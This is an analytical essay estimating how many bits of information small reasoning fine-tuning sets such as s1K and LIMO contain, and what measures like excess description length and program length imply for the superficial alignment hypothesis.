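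The results in *SoFT* imply that the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has a loss of about 1.25 bits per token on mathematics reasoning traces and 2.5 bits on science traces. This loss equals the distance between the ordinary SFT targets and the model's own predictions, which can be calculated from two figures that Jing and colleagues report: the distance for certain softened targets, and the fraction this is of the distance for ordinary SFT. The 9,000 mathematics examples average about 4,900 tokens and the 9,000 science examples about 3,000, so the science set has 38% fewer tokens but roughly 25% more bits.

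Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives about one bit per token as typical of language model datasets. If s1K is typical for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it contains about 4.7 million bits, or 0.6 megabytes. At 1.25 bits per token it would contain 5.9 million bits, though a 32-billion-parameter model should predict the traces better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model does.

This is a lot of information compared with what a model gets from reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines estimate that common methods provide about one bit per attempt, because the model receives a single reward at the end. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained this way, made 5.3 million attempts, so it received about 5.3 million bits. By this rough count, s1K's thousand traces contain nearly as much information as all the rewards used to train R1-Zero. This supports the objection that "a thousand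 examples" understates the size of the set.

### How many of those bits are useful?

The 4.7 million bits are an upper limit on what the model could learn from s1K, because it would need that many to memorize every word. Many of those bits must record arbitrary choices, such as whether the teacher wrote "so" or "therefore". Memorizing these choices would not help the model with new problems, just as a record of 1,000 coin flips contains 1,000 bits but does not help anyone predict the next flip.

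Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to separate the useful part. They add up the model's loss on each training example just before it first trains on that example, then subtract what the finished model would lose on the same number of new examples:

excess description length = Σ (loss at first sight) − n × (final loss per new example)

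For coin flips, the two terms are equal on average, so the result is zero. As a made-up example, suppose that the loss on s1K averaged 1.0 bits per token on the first training pass and that the trained model's loss on similar new traces was 0.9. The excess description length, which measures the useful information, would be 0.1 × 4.7 million, or 470,000 bits, a tenth of the total.

This measure can mislead when developers repeat their data. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, training for more epochs raised the loss on new traces even as the models solved more problems. The measure could therefore fall, or even become negative, as the model improved. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens when measuring a capability, partly because a model learns the format quickly, which can look like a gain in ability. Scoring only the answer might also avoid the problem with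 repetition, since a model can reach the right answer in different words from the teacher's. But no measure of a set's content can explain why repetition helps, because repeating examples adds no new information.

Learning more of the teacher's text doesn't guarantee a better model. For each demonstrated token, Jing and colleagues measured how much training closed the gap between the base model's probability and a probability of 1. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, their own method closed only 7.2% of the gap and had the best average score over eight benchmarks, 54.2. DFT, a method that puts more weight on tokens the model already gives a high probability, closed 41.2% and scored 49.4, below the base model's 50.8.

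### The superficial alignment hypothesis as a claim about program length

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) use bits to make the hypothesis more precise. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. With a model's weights θ available to the program at no cost, this becomes

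C(task at score δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ using θ

According to the hypothesis, many tasks would need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. On this view, fine-tuning is superficial if it adds little information to what the model already contains.

Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs and measured those. They tried three kinds:

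- A program can contain a compressed prompt, which it places before each question.
- A program can contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them. The model's own predictions do the compressing, so the cost is close to the sum of bits defined above.
- A program can contain the weights of a small adapter.

Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-sized ones, and adapters among the longest. On the GSM8K word problems, three pretrained models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The best result for Olmo3-7B was 67.6%, compared with 1.1% for the same network with random weights, so pretraining was necessary.

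Post-training made the programs much shorter. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped the post-trained version. This may be partly because its post-training data already included the GSM8K training problems, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge.

An even smaller change can be enough for a model that is already good at the task. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by adjusting 13 parameters, which take up 208 bits at 16 bits each. SFT with 13 parameters reached only 83%, perhaps because some of that capacity went to imitating the wording of the solutions.

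The table compares these figures with the two reasoning sets, assuming one bit per token.

| What the bits store | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| 13 parameters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 91% on GSM8K | 208 |
| Program for Olmo3-32B, 72.2% on GSM8K | 4,358 |
| Program for Olmo3-32B, 78.4% on GSM8K | 1.2 million |
| s1K | 4.7 million |
| Program for pretrained Olmo3-7B, 67.6% on GSM8K | 5 million |
| LIMO, second version | 8.9 million |
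| Program for pretrained SmolLM3, 58.4% on GSM8K | 50 billion |

Together with a short training script and its questions, s1K is a program of this kind. It raises Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME24 from 26.7% to 50.0%. It is about a thousand times as long as the 4,358-bit program, far more than the "few kilobytes" that Vergara-Browne and colleagues emphasize. A much shorter program might do as well, but we can't infer that from GSM8K, which is far easier than AIME24.

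All of these lengths are upper limits, and some are very loose. SmolLM3 has three billion parameters, so 50 billion bits is about enough to store all its weights. Grade-school arithmetic is unlikely to require that much new information.

Program length also leaves out the work of finding the program. For example, someone who already had the s1 pool could specify which 1,000 of its 59,029 examples belong to s1K in about 7,300 bits, less than a kilobyte. Training on those examples gave an AIME24 score 13 points higher than training on a random 1,000. But choosing the s1K examples required Gemini's traces and two other models' attempts at tens of thousands of questions.

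### Do gains that grow with more data refute the hypothesis?

If fine-tuning only draws out an existing ability, we might expect a few examples to bring out all of it. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* tests this by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral models on sets of up to 10,000 examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

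P ∝ D^(1/b)

Under this formula, every tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b were 4, the factor would be about 1.8. The pattern can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but accuracy didn't level off after a few hundred examples. Tokens grew along with examples, so the gains could come from either.

The model improved in reasoning as well as style. GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. The model scored 46.5% on GSM8K after training on 1,000 GSM8K examples, compared with 14.7% after training on 1,000 LIMA examples. LIMA's general demonstrations of how to answer questions were evidently not enough to bring out the model's full ability in arithmetic.

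Models fine-tuned on larger sets also tend to do better on competition problems. LIMO's AIME24 score kept rising up to 2,000 examples, though by only 0.9 points between 800 and 1,200. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model, fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%, well above s1's score. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match that result.

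Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a model may need only a little information to reach a good score and much more to reach the best possible one. Their definition allows for this by including the target score. The reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. They decline to say how short a program must be, or how high the score must be, for fine-tuning to count as superficial, so a finding that more data helps doesn't contradict the hypothesis.

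### One training set, very different gains

The number of examples or tokens in a training set can't explain why the same set helps some models far more than others. LIMO, for example, improved Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct far more than the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on the same 800 examples, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 2.5% on AIME24 and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 68.3%.

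The number of bits in a set depends on the base model, but here it probably predicts the wrong ranking. A weaker model should assign lower probability to LIMO's traces, so the set would contain more bits for Qwen1.5 than for Qwen2.5. Yet Qwen1.5 performed far worse after fine-tuning. Much of the low-probability text may be of no use to a model that can't follow the mathematics.

Program length handles this case better. LIMO is a program that reaches 63.3% with Qwen2.5 but not with Qwen1.5, so the newer model must contain something that makes the task easier. We can't determine from program length whether that is the finished skill or only the background needed to learn it, because either would shorten the program.

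Donoway and colleagues describe how a tiny amount of training could bring out a skill the model already has. Suppose that a model can follow any of 1,024 rules and considers them equally likely. If only one rule gives the answer in a training example, the model assigns that answer a probability of 1/1,024, and seeing it provides 10 bits, enough to identify the rule. A model that knew none of the rules would still have to learn the right one.

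They contrast this with a task made up of many separate concepts, all of which the model has to see before it can do the task well. If each example shows one of 100 concepts at random, the model needs about 520 examples on average to see them all. A thousand examples would be enough for about 170 concepts. A long trace may use several concepts, so a thousand traces could cover many more, and the number of examples would then understate how much the set can teach.

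The two cases should produce different learning curves. When a model is choosing among skills it already has, the first few examples should help most. When it has to learn many concepts, each new example should help more than the last until the model has seen nearly all of them. *Bits That Count*, which applies excess description length to real models, reports that the curves do differ, and that drawing out existing knowledge takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching something new. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to achieve a large part of a model's best performance.

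*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* offers similar evidence. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

Most of LIMO's gain came from the first 400 examples, which fits the curve for an existing skill. But those examples contain about four million tokens, so the model could have learned new concepts before reaching the end of them. Training on 1, 5, 20 and 80 of the same traces would show whether the gain comes almost at once or builds up. Each run would need a similar number of updates, so that the smallest sets don't fail just because training was too short.
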